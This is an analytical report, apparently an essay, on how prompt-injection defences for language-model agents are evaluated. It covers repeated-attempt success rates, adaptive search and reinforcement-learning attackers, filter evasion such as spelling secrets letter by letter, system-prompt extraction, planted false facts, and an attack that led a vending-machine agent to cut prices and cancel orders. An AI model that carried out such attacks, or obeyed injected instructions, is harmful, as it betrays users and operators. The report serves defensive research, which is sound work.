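Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. The Claude models had no protection aimed specifically at injections, while the other developers' public versions may have had some. Anthropic left out models that participants had attacked in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look weaker. Newer Claude models have appeared since. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its system card, and Anthropic announced an upgrade to Fable in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

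Attacks on Fable 5.1 rarely succeed even with 15 attempts. Anthropic counted five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. If attempts are independent, this rate implies a 0.7% chance of success within ten attempts and 1.0% within 15, which match the published figures. With so few successes, these rates are about ten and 15 times the single-attempt rate. A perfect defence would lower the 15-attempt rate by one percentage point, and the evidence for it would still be five stopped attacks.

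### What a long series does to a defence's measured value

When attacks succeed more often, allowing more attempts can considerably change how much a defence appears to add. In the February card, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking against the stronger version of Shade while the model operated a computer screen.

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Absolute difference | Relative reduction |
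|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 17.8% | 9.7% | 8.1 points | 46% |
| Within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points | 27% |

When the attacker gets 200 attempts instead of one, the absolute difference more than doubles, but the relative reduction falls from nearly half to about a quarter. A developer could make the safeguards look better or worse just by choosing which number of attempts and which measure to report.

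The second row also rests on less evidence than its percentages suggest. Anthropic later said its computer-use test had 14 scenarios, so 78.6% and 57.1% correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios. The safeguards therefore protected a net three scenarios. Even if only those three changed, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance alone.

Results from the first version of this test show how unstable such small counts are. With standard thinking, safeguards cut single-attempt success against Opus 4.5 from 0.71% to 0.32%, and success within 200 attempts from 28.6% (four scenarios) to 14.3% (two). For the older Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, Anthropic found that single-attempt success fell from 14.2% to 9.1% with safeguards, while success within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. That rise is one extra scenario, so chance could easily account for it.

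A strong enough attacker can break every scenario with or without the defence, in which case the number of scenarios broken doesn't show any effect of the defence. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 in coding environments against the more heavily trained Shade attacker, probes cut the success rate per attempt from 90.93% to 18.21%, a reduction of 80%. But the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts, with the probes on or off.

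### Blocking and delaying

The two counts give different results for the probes because a defence can help in two ways. It can block the attacker completely in some scenarios, or it can delay the attacker by making each attempt less likely to work while leaving every scenario open. The probes on Opus 5 mostly delayed this attacker, who needed about 1.1 attempts per success on average without them and 5.5 with them.

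Two hypothetical defences could be applied to the mixture that fitted Opus 4.5, in which 63% of scenarios are vulnerable. The first makes half of the vulnerable scenarios immune, and the second halves the chance that an attempt succeeds in each of them. A test of single attempts can't distinguish these defences, because both halve the average success rate.

| Attempts | No defence | Half of vulnerable scenarios closed | Chance per attempt halved |
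|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 34% | 17% | 20% |
| 100 | 63% | 31% | 62% |

After 100 attempts, the first defence still halves the attacker's success, but the second has almost no effect. Delaying the attacker can still be valuable if attempts cost money or failures raise an alarm, but it is much less valuable against an automated attacker who can keep trying for hours unnoticed.

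Effort to first success measures delay as the number of attempts, hours or dollars an attacker needs to break a scenario, recorded with the defence on and then off. It can still show a difference when every scenario is eventually broken and success within *k* attempts is 100% in both conditions. Scenarios that remain unbroken at the end of the test belong in the results as "more than 200 attempts", since dropping them would discard the cases where the defence did best.

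### Nine configurations under sustained attack

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of effort for a chat assistant with three secrets in its system prompt. The attacker was a language model that wrote ten attacks per round, kept the most promising and revised them based on the assistant's replies. Both sides ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. Any fragment of the system prompt in a reply counted as a leak, scored from 0 to 1 for severity. The table gives the number of rounds until a leak scored at least 0.9, the value of all three secrets together.

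| Defence | Rounds until a severe leak |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Input filter | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Everything except the output filter | None in 500 |
| Output filter alone | None in 500 |
| Everything combined | None in 500 |

A short test would have made the defence with rules at both ends of the prompt look much stronger than it was. Over 25 rounds it leaked in 0.4% of attacks, or one minor leak in 250. Over 277 rounds it leaked in 3.8%, and the worst leak scored 0.95. If the rate had been 3.8% from the start, the probability of at most one leak in 250 attacks would have been below 1 in 1,000. The attacker had evidently improved, so the independence formula would have predicted too few successes here.

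The ranking of the defences is less certain than it looks in the table, because each time comes from a single campaign and the wait for a first success varies widely. Even if the input filter and the rules at both ends had the same constant chance of failing in each round, about a quarter of paired campaigns would produce waits as far apart as 39 and 277 rounds.

The scoring program found no leaks past the output filter in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. This result was almost guaranteed, because the filter blocked replies containing text from the system prompt and the scoring program looked for the same text. A secret that the model spelled out letter by letter or put into code could have passed the filter without counting as a leak, and Deep and colleagues acknowledge that their matching misses such cases. They conclude that fixed rules outside the model should enforce security. There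 is a good argument for this, since an attacker cannot persuade a fixed rule to make an exception, and a program can search for a secret that is a short, known string. Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

A more informative test compared the full combination of defences with the same combination minus the output filter. Without the filter, there were 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks, but none scored above 0.10, whereas leaking a single secret would have scored 0.30. As far as the scoring could detect, the remaining layers together therefore kept every secret, although each of those tested alone had failed within 277 rounds. On that evidence, the output filter's measured contribution to the full combination was to stop 23 minor leaks.

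The researchers also attacked three undefended models with their default safety settings on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak, longer than any single prompt defence had lasted on Gemini. But each model served as its own attacker, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was worse at attacking.

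### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some attacks work so rarely that no practical number of attempts will reveal them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how often such successes occur from attacks that mostly fail. Each attack has some chance of working, which they call its elicitation probability. A single run shows only whether the attack worked that time, so they measure this probability by running the attack many times or, with less computation, by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply.

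The next step is to see how the strongest attack improves as the collection grows. Let *p* be the elicitation probability that only one attack in *n* exceeds. Under a standard assumption about the extremes of large samples, there is a straight-line relationship

ln(1/*n*) = *a* × *ψ* + *b*, where *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

The researchers fit the constants *a* and *b* to the ten strongest attacks in the test. Every tenfold increase in the number of attacks multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. In the invented example below, the factor is 0.75 and the tester has data only for the first two rows.

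| Number of attacks | −ln *p* for the strongest | Its chance of working on each run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Running each of the 1,000 attacks once would probably produce no successes, but a collection of 100,000 attacks is forecast to contain one that works about 1 time in 50.

The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models of the 3 and 3.5 generations. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the most effective request were that close, and about a third were too low. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

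These forecasts assume that future attacks will come from the same source as the tested ones and that attackers won't adapt. The experiments covered increases of at most a thousandfold, and a fit to ten points can vary a lot from sample to sample. Jones and colleagues forecast how models behave and did not compare defences. A tester could make one forecast with a defence and one without, but if each may be wrong by a factor of ten, the comparison can't reveal a defence that halves the risk, though it might reveal one that cuts the risk by a factor of a thousand.

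### How many attempts a real attacker gets

These long series may be unrealistic, because few real attackers get 200 attempts at one target. Anthropic makes this point about its own Shade tests. It says that a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and that every failed attempt increases the chance of detection. If an alarm stops most attackers after five attempts, the success rate within 200 attempts exaggerates the danger and may also undervalue a defence that only delays a successful attack.

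An attacker can make many attempts without targeting the same victim twice. If an email sent to a thousand inboxes had a 0.1% chance of compromising the AI agent reading each one, it would compromise one agent on average.

Even that calculation may understate the risk, because an average success rate combines a few attacks that work often with many that never work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again on the same model. An attacker could use a private account to search for an attack that works often, without any victim seeing the failures, and then send out only that one. If it were sent to a thousand agents built on the same model and set up in much the same way, it could compromise hundreds of them on the first attempt.

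## What happens to near-zero scores when the attacker adapts?

More attempts help an attacker only if some of the attacks can work. A static attack that a filter recognises will fail however many times it is repeated. An adaptive attacker rewrites the attack based on how the defended system responds, and many defences with near-zero scores on static attacks have failed against adaptive ones. Researchers working on image classifiers discovered this years before language models became common.

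### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

An image classifier sorts pictures into categories. Attackers can fool one with an adversarial example, a picture altered so slightly that a person would still classify it correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, studied ten methods for detecting such pictures. They considered an attacker who did not know about the detector, one who knew how its developers had trained it, and one who knew it in full detail.

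One defence caught 98.5% of the attacks from an attacker who did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed their attack at the defended classifier itself, the attack succeeded every time. They also attacked the classifier without the defence, and found that all the defence did against an informed attacker was force them to alter pictures about 10% more on average.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explained many of these misleading scores. Strong attacks on classifiers usually follow a gradient, a calculation of which small changes to a picture will push the classifier towards a mistake. Of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year, seven disrupted this calculation, for instance by adding randomness, so the usual attacks missed adversarial examples that still existed. The researchers used attacks that worked around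 the problem and broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

They also listed signs that a low score comes from a faulty attack. One check, a kind of positive control, is to let the attacker change a picture without limit. Such an attack should always succeed, so a success rate below 100% means that the attack needs fixing.

Developers of defences began to run adaptive attacks themselves, but these were often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences whose developers had already tried such attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because they must be tailored to each defence. There is still no complete solution. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), training classifiers on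 adversarial examples has withstood adaptive attacks, but it scales poorly to larger models and reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues argued that developers of defences for language models had forgotten these lessons. Most were testing against fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that had little computing power and no adaptation to the defence. The researchers chose 12 well-known defences from four families and attacked each one:

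- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO adds a prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks, so they change the baseline and are not added layers.
- **Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate classifier to flag suspicious text.
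- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and flags any action that the agent takes both times.

All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposed candidate attacks, scored them by trying them on the defended system, selected the most promising, and updated its approach before proposing more.

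Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model made five proposals in a row, receiving the system's reply and a score after each, and training steered it towards proposals that scored well. The search attack kept a pool of earlier attempts. One language model wrote variations on them, another rated the results from 1 to 10, and the search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The gradient attack calculated which changes of wording would make the forbidden output more likely. In the human attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

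These attackers need different kinds of access. The paper distinguishes attackers who can inspect a model's parameters, those who can see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and those who see only the output. Against filters, the search attack also received the filter's confidence score. Assuming attackers have that score is reasonable for filters that anyone can download and run privately, but less reasonable for Google's proprietary Model Armor.

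The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded. The static figures come from the defences' original papers or from a fixed attack template that Nasr and colleagues ran.

| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% |
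| Model Armor, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| MELON, on Llama 3.3 70B | 23% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how MELON works |

Of the remaining defences, RPO failed against 98% of attacks, and Circuit Breakers and StruQ failed against all of them. The attacker also got past Data Sentinel in every case, although its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The attacker who knew how MELON works quickly found a way to make the agent behave differently in the two runs.

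The search attack was allowed 800 attempts, many more than the static one, so the adaptive column reflects the extra attempts as well as the adaptation. But the search seldom needed all 800. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 14 to 46 queries, depending on the defence.

The 1% in the first row is also due more to the model than to the defence. That score came from using Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, where the same static attacks succeeded only 5% of the time without it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it.

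### The same attacks without the defences

Nasr and colleagues remark that the types of attack that beat the prompting defences did not differ measurably from those that beat the same models without them. This suggests that the defences added little, because they probably didn't block any whole type of attack. But a defence that stopped half of the successful attacks of every type would also leave the mix of types unchanged, so measuring what the defences added requires an undefended run with the same attacker. The paper's appendix includes one.

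| Defence | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | 0% | 81% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 0% | 71% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 0% | 56% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 0% | 71% | 0% | 89% |

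The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with any of the defences or without one. The search attack succeeded in 75% of the scenarios when the model was undefended, so the zero baseline came from a weak attack.

The defences also differed under search. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate by 28 percentage points and PIGuard by 26, while PromptGuard made no difference. The test had only 80 scenarios, so the 95% confidence interval for Spotlighting's reduction runs from about 13 to 43 points, and gaps of four or six points could easily be chance. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences give no improvement over the undefended model. That conclusion fits the Gemini results well, but not Spotlighting's result on GPT-5 Mini. They expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. If so, Spotlighting would have delayed the attack there but not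 blocked it.

The row for Protect AI is not directly comparable with the others. This filter made some of the attacker's goals impossible by removing the secret that the attacker wanted to steal, and the researchers left those goals out of its score. The score therefore omits attacks that the filter prevented, so the higher figure (81% against 75%) is not evidence that the filter helped the attacker.

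The delay is clearer with the training defences. MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B. Search broke 96% of scenarios on it and 100% on the original, but the median number of queries to the first success rose from 14 on the original to 37 on MetaSecAlign. Both medians cover only the scenarios that search broke.

The human competition also included undefended runs, with one task for each defence. In 17 of the 30 model-defence pairings, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence on. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 43.7% with Spotlighting and 28.8% without. The defences probably didn't help attackers. Participants chose how much effort to spend on each task, and the rules rewarded shorter versions of an attack that already worked, so one discovery could lead to many successful submissions. MELON did better than the other defences, with lower rates on five of six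 models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended thinking, the rate fell from 11.1% to 0.4%.

Humans and search also attacked the same 29 scenarios, each a combination of model, defence and task. Search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one human succeeded in every one. But many people attacked each scenario, while search had a single run. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than search. In OpenAI's later test of GPT-5.1, however, a trained attack model succeeded in far more scenarios than human contestants had.

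Nasr and colleagues concede that filters are still useful because they block some unsophisticated attackers. In their tests, for example, PIGuard cut the static attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to zero, although it also roughly halved the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed. The paper's results do not extend to every kind of defence, because it left out those that fix the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted material. The attack was certain to fail against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios, which is why the paper excluded them.

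### Defences outside their original tests

Even without an adaptive attacker, a defence can fail when it is tested beyond the examples its developers used. In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) tested Data Sentinel, which missed no attacks on its developers' benchmark but missed 67% on the paper's own broader, fixed collection. These rates measure only missed detections, so they do not show how many of the missed attacks a model would have obeyed.

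*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences on 13 collections of tasks, including question answering, summarising and code completion. It used Qwen3-4B, a small open model with a high baseline. The static attack combined several known tricks in a fixed template. In the adaptive attack, a language model rewrote the injection using ten strategies, then made it less conspicuous if the defence had detected it or more forceful if the model had ignored it.

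| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Relative reduction, static | Relative reduction, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% | | |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 86% | 94% | 13% |
| Data Sentinel | 12% | 45% | 83% | 55% |
| DataFilter | 22% | 58% | 69% | 41% |
| PIGuard | 22% | 79% | 69% | 20% |
| PromptGuard | 25% | 92% | 65% | 7% |
| PromptArmor | 58% | 92% | 19% | 7% |

The adaptive attack changed the ranking of the defences as well as their scores. PISanitizer, which removes injected text before the model reads it, was the best of these six against the static attack but did worse than Data Sentinel, DataFilter and PIGuard against the adaptive one.

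The adaptive attack succeeded much less often against two other systems. Its success rate was 21% against SecAlign++, a model trained to resist injections, and 1% against Attention Tracker, a detector. But Attention Tracker rejected so much harmless material that the model's average score on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 15%.

Geng and colleagues also tested attacks that contained no instructions. The attacker planted a false fact in a document, and the model repeated it when a user asked about the subject. This worked 81% of the time, both on the undefended model and with PIGuard, which looks for injected instructions. On two older benchmarks with ordinary injections, PIGuard had cut success rates of 44% and 72% to zero.

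Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, asked whether the benchmarks were too easy. They built a deliberately simple defence, the Sanitizer, in which a language model rewrites the output of the agent's tools and leaves out anything that looks like an injection. With GPT-4o, it lowered the attack success rate from 58% to 0% on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and from 56% to 0% on another benchmark. The researchers took this as evidence that the benchmarks needed stronger attacks.

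They also found that a faulty benchmark can make the undefended attack success rate too high. Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to those the agent had selected and counted any use of the added tools as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the undefended success rate fell from 74% to 9%. A defence tested on the original version would get credit for preventing tool use that no injection had caused.

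Bhagwatkar and colleagues then attacked the Sanitizer and PromptArmor in three stages on AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed.

| Stage | Added successes, PromptArmor | Added successes, Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Existing static attacks | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Seven new deceptive templates | 64.0% | 12.5% |
| Adaptive attacker who knows the defence | 3.5% | 17.5% |
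| Total | 75.5% | 30.0% |

Most of PromptArmor's failures came from the new templates, which were fixed before the test, and adaptation added little. For the Sanitizer, adaptation accounted for more than half of the successful attacks. The paper gives no attack success rate for an undefended agent under the same three stages, so a total of 30% could mean that the Sanitizer stopped most of these attacks or only a few.

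*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), an extension of AgentDojo, tests adapted attacks both with and without a defence. A language model had six rounds to improve each injection. On the older GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every static attack, but the adapted attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. With no defence they succeeded 52.4% of the time, so PIGuard still prevented nearly half of the successes. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without any defence, and Ma and colleagues point out that every defence they added "inherits" this near-zero score.

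Defences that restrict actions held up better in this test than filters, which look for suspicious text. Progent, which limits the agent to actions that fit the user's request, kept the success rate of adapted attacks to 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini. An attacker can disguise an instruction as ordinary data, but the disguise doesn't help if the resulting action is forbidden. Filters did worst when the user left the choice of action to outside material, for example by asking the agent to complete every task on a web page. PIGuard, a filter, let through 54.2% of the adapted attacks on such requests and 17.3% on requests that specified everything.

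### Adaptive tests with near-zero scores

An adaptive attack can also be too weak, and this has become a practical problem with the newest models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests in which 16 AI agents worked together on each injection. The agents formed eight teams, shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Together they had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios.

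The Google DeepMind researchers varied which model controlled the attacking agents. When three Gemini Flash models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, none broke any scenarios within 150 attempts. When Argon attacked itself, it broke 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320.

By the rule of three, zero successes in 100 scenarios give an upper bound of about 3%. That bound was correct for the weaker attackers but far too low for the stronger one. Calling an attack "adaptive" therefore doesn't make a zero more meaningful unless the tester also shows that the attacker is capable. The Flash models passed a basic check of this kind, each breaking more than 80% of scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash, but they were still too weak to test Argon.

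The attacker's goals in these tests were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a session about tutoring. Kurakin and colleagues chose these goals to measure whether a model follows injected instructions, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model might obey a harmless injection but refuse a harmful one, so 34% is not an estimate of how often attackers could steal data from Argon.

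The tests also ran without Google's defences outside the model, so the results are baselines. The researchers recommend adding further layers, but this experiment didn't measure how much those layers would contribute. In a separate test with Google's outside defences on, their method broke 6 of 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash, compared with 99% on the same model without them. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the separate test also used different scenarios, harmful goals, another attacking model and only 25 attempts.

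### Worst-case and likely attackers

Researchers disagree about how much effort an evaluation should assume the attacker will make. Nasr and colleagues follow the computer security convention that the attacker knows the system's design and has ample computing power. On this view, a defence that fails after a day's work on a cluster of processors is insecure, because a determined attacker can pay for that day. Athalye and colleagues also argue for starting with the strongest attacks, because a defender who claims security has to show that no attack can succeed, and a single success refutes the claim.

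Ma and colleagues accept this kind of evaluation as a worst-case stress test but doubt that it works as a routine benchmark, because people often helped to produce the attacks, which makes the results hard to reproduce. The attacker in *AutoDojo* needs fewer resources and less information. It learns only how often an injection succeeds, does not know which defence is running, and must write one injection that works for users with different requests. This attacker is a better model of someone who posts a malicious review on a hotel website and waits for agents to read it.

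The two positions are closer than they appear. Ma and colleagues describe the attacker in the earlier paper as having access to the model's weights, but only the gradient attack needed that access, and Nasr and colleagues used that attack against just one of the 12 defences. The budgets were not enormous either. An ordinary criminal with a private account could easily run a search that succeeds within 50 queries.

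A small budget still makes it hard to claim that a defence withstands adaptive attacks. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a method of training models against injections, reports an attempt to run such an attack. The attack program never received a signal that one candidate was better than another, so it could not improve its attacks. The researchers did not count this as a success for their defence and limited their claims to static attacks. They were right to do so, because an adaptive attack that cannot improve is no stronger a test than a static one.

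*AttriGuard* (2026) offers somewhat stronger evidence. Its developers first allowed the attacker 200 queries in each of 61 scenarios, then raised the limit to 500 on Gemini 2.5. The extra queries led to noticeably more successes against earlier defences but none against AttriGuard, which suggests that its low score was not due to the 200-query limit. But the result applies only to that search method. Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, even though humans broke every scenario that both attempted.

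The choice of attacker depends on what the developer wants to claim. A developer who would rely on a filter to let an agent make payments unsupervised needs to test the worst case, since one working attack can spread to every user of the same system. Estimating how many crude attacks a filter will stop next month instead requires attacks like those users actually receive. For that estimate, PIGuard's reduction from 30% to zero on the static attack may be more informative than its reduction from 100% to 71% under search.

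Estimates based on the likely attacker go out of date because attackers can switch to better models. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as both attacker and target, 27% of scenarios were broken within 150 attempts. When they replaced the attacker with Argon and left the target unchanged, 66% were broken within the same number of attempts.

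## How can an adaptive test be fair to both the defended and the undefended system?

An adaptive attack on a defended system shows whether an attacker can break it, but not how much the defence contributed. Measuring that requires a second, equally strong attack on the undefended system. If one attack is stronger, the difference in results partly reflects the difference between the attackers.

### The crossed design

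In a crossed design, an attacker develops one set of attacks against the undefended system and another against the defended one, and the tester runs both sets on both systems. The figures below are invented for an example filter that scans incoming text.

| | Success on the undefended system | Success on the defended system |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks developed against the undefended system | 40% | 4% |
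| Attacks developed against the defended system | 36% | 33% |

The first row is an ordinary comparison of the system with and without the filter, using transferred attacks. The filter cuts their success by 36 points, but the attacker who wrote them had never encountered it. After training against the filter, the attacker succeeds 33% of the time.

The second row, by contrast, understates the filter's effect at only 3 points, because these attacks are disguised in a way that gets most of them past the filter. An attacker facing the undefended system would drop the disguise and use the attacks that work 40% of the time. The fair comparison is therefore diagonal, from 40% for undisguised attacks on the undefended system to 33% for disguised attacks on the defended one. By this measure, the filter lowers the attack success rate by 7 points. Four of those points come from the disguise, which makes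 the attacks less effective, and three come from disguised attacks that the filter still stops.

In general, the value of a defence against an attacker with budget *B* is

*V*(*B*) = *u*(*B*) − *d*(*B*)

where *u* is the success rate of the best attack that the budget can buy on the undefended system, and *d* is the same for the defended system. The best attack on a system need not come from the set developed against it. If the second set had succeeded 45% of the time on the undefended system, then 45% would be the better estimate of *u*, and the first campaign would evidently have missed something. Taking the higher of two noisy scores favours the luckier one, so testers should choose the best attack on one batch of runs and score it on a fresh batch.

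No campaign is certain to find the best possible attack, so tests tend to underestimate both *u* and *d*. A developer who puts little effort into attacking the defended system will underestimate *d* and so overrate the defence. A critic who spends months attacking the defended system but measures the baseline with an old list of attacks will underestimate *u* and so underrate the defence.

The crossed design does not remove a floor effect. Since *d* can't be negative, *V* can't exceed *u*. If the best attack on the undefended system succeeds 0.2% of the time, the defence can't lower that attacker's success rate by more than 0.2 percentage points. The tester then needs a stronger attacker, such as the one that raised Gemini 4 Argon's score from zero to 13% in the Google DeepMind tests.

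### Making the two campaigns equal

Making the same number of attempts against each system may require very different amounts of computing. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested the rule-based defence Progent and found that the defended agent made about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task. With equal computing time, the undefended system would face roughly 15 attempts for every one on the defended system, and the defence would look more effective because it was attacked less often. The number of attempts is the fairer unit for a hosted service, where the attacker doesn't pay for the target's computing. Computing time matters more if attackers run their own copy of the system.

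The attacker's budget should also include practice. OpenAI set its attack model, GPT-Red, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red refined its attacks on a simulated agent that closely resembled the real one, then used them on the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. Counting only the attempts on the live agent would leave out most of GPT-Red's work.

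The feedback an attacker receives can matter as much as the number of attempts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained to find prompt injections that work on the agent in OpenAI's browser. The attacker could send a draft to a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning and actions before choosing a final version. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders. Such detail is especially useful when nearly every attempt fails, because an attacker learns little from being told only that an attempt failed.

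Giving both campaigns this kind of access is fair, but the defence may change what the attacker sees. A filter might return only an error message where the undefended model would have replied at length. If real attackers would see the same message, withholding that information is part of the defence's value, and the test should withhold it too. If they could download the filter and query it privately, the tester should give the attacker its scores.

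Both attackers should also know the same things about the model, its tools and its tasks. The attacker facing the defended system should normally know how the defence works too. Narisetty and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole design and can revise attacks against it, but can't alter the model's weights or the layer that enforces the rules. If the tester keeps the design secret, the result combines the value of secrecy with the value of the defence. The tester can separate the two by running the defended campaign once with an attacker who knows the design and once with an attacker who doesn't.

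Errors in judging success can distort the comparison even when the judge makes them at the same rate on both systems. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that no single automatic grader covers the variety of goals a prompt injection can have. Suppose a judge mistakes 0.5% of failed attacks for successes, and that in 10,000 attempts on each system, 200 attacks really succeed without the defence and 20 with it. The judge adds about 50 false successes to each count, so the measured success rates are 2.5% and 0.7%. The defence reduced successful attacks by 90%, but the reduction appears to be only 72%.

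An adaptive attacker can make this worse by learning to produce whatever the judge mistakes for a success. A judge that reads only the model's replies may also count an injection as successful when the model followed it but a fixed rule then blocked the action. A program that checks the outcome, such as whether any money moved, avoids most of these errors. Anthropic uses such a program in its browser test. Where no program can decide, people can read the apparent successes without knowing which system produced them.

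Human attackers learn from one campaign to the next. Someone who has spent a week on the undefended system will bring tested ideas to the defended one, so the defended system faces a better attacker. Testers can assign participants to the two systems at random, or have half start on each system and then switch. The prizes should also be equal, because people put more effort into whatever pays more.

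Using the same stopping rule for both systems can still give them unequal attack budgets. Suppose a search may make up to 800 attempts per scenario but stops after 50 failures in a row. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success on the undefended system, only 0.5% of searches will stop without a single success. If the chance is 1% on the defended system, 61% will, although nearly all of them would have succeeded within 800 attempts. Making the same fixed number of attempts on both systems avoids the problem.

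### How adaptive the published tests are

Developers use the word "adaptive" for quite different tests. The last two columns of the table show whether the attacker in each test adjusted to the model and to the defence.

| Test | Where the attacks came from | Adjusted to the model | Adjusted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's injection benchmark | Competitions against other models | No | No |
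| Anthropic's browser test | Tests against Claude Opus 4.7 | No | Not reported |
| Shade coding test | Training against earlier Claude models | No | Not reported |
| GPT-Red on GPT-5.1 | Self-play, then attacks on GPT-5.1 | Yes | No added defence in the test |
| Progent test by Narisetty and colleagues | One hand-written template | No | Yes |

Anthropic's Shade tests are presented as measuring attackers who refine their attacks by interacting with the model being tested, but most of this refinement takes place on other models. Gray Swan trains the attacker against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged against the latest ones, on the same scenarios. Shade therefore has the advantage of having trained on the test scenarios, which an outside attacker would lack, and the disadvantage of never having trained against the new model. These errors work in opposite directions, but there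 is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Whether Shade was trained against Anthropic's probes matters more for measuring a defence. Anthropic's account of the training mentions earlier models but not the probes. If Shade was trained without the probes, its results with them on belong in the top right cell of the crossed table, where the invented filter looked excellent.

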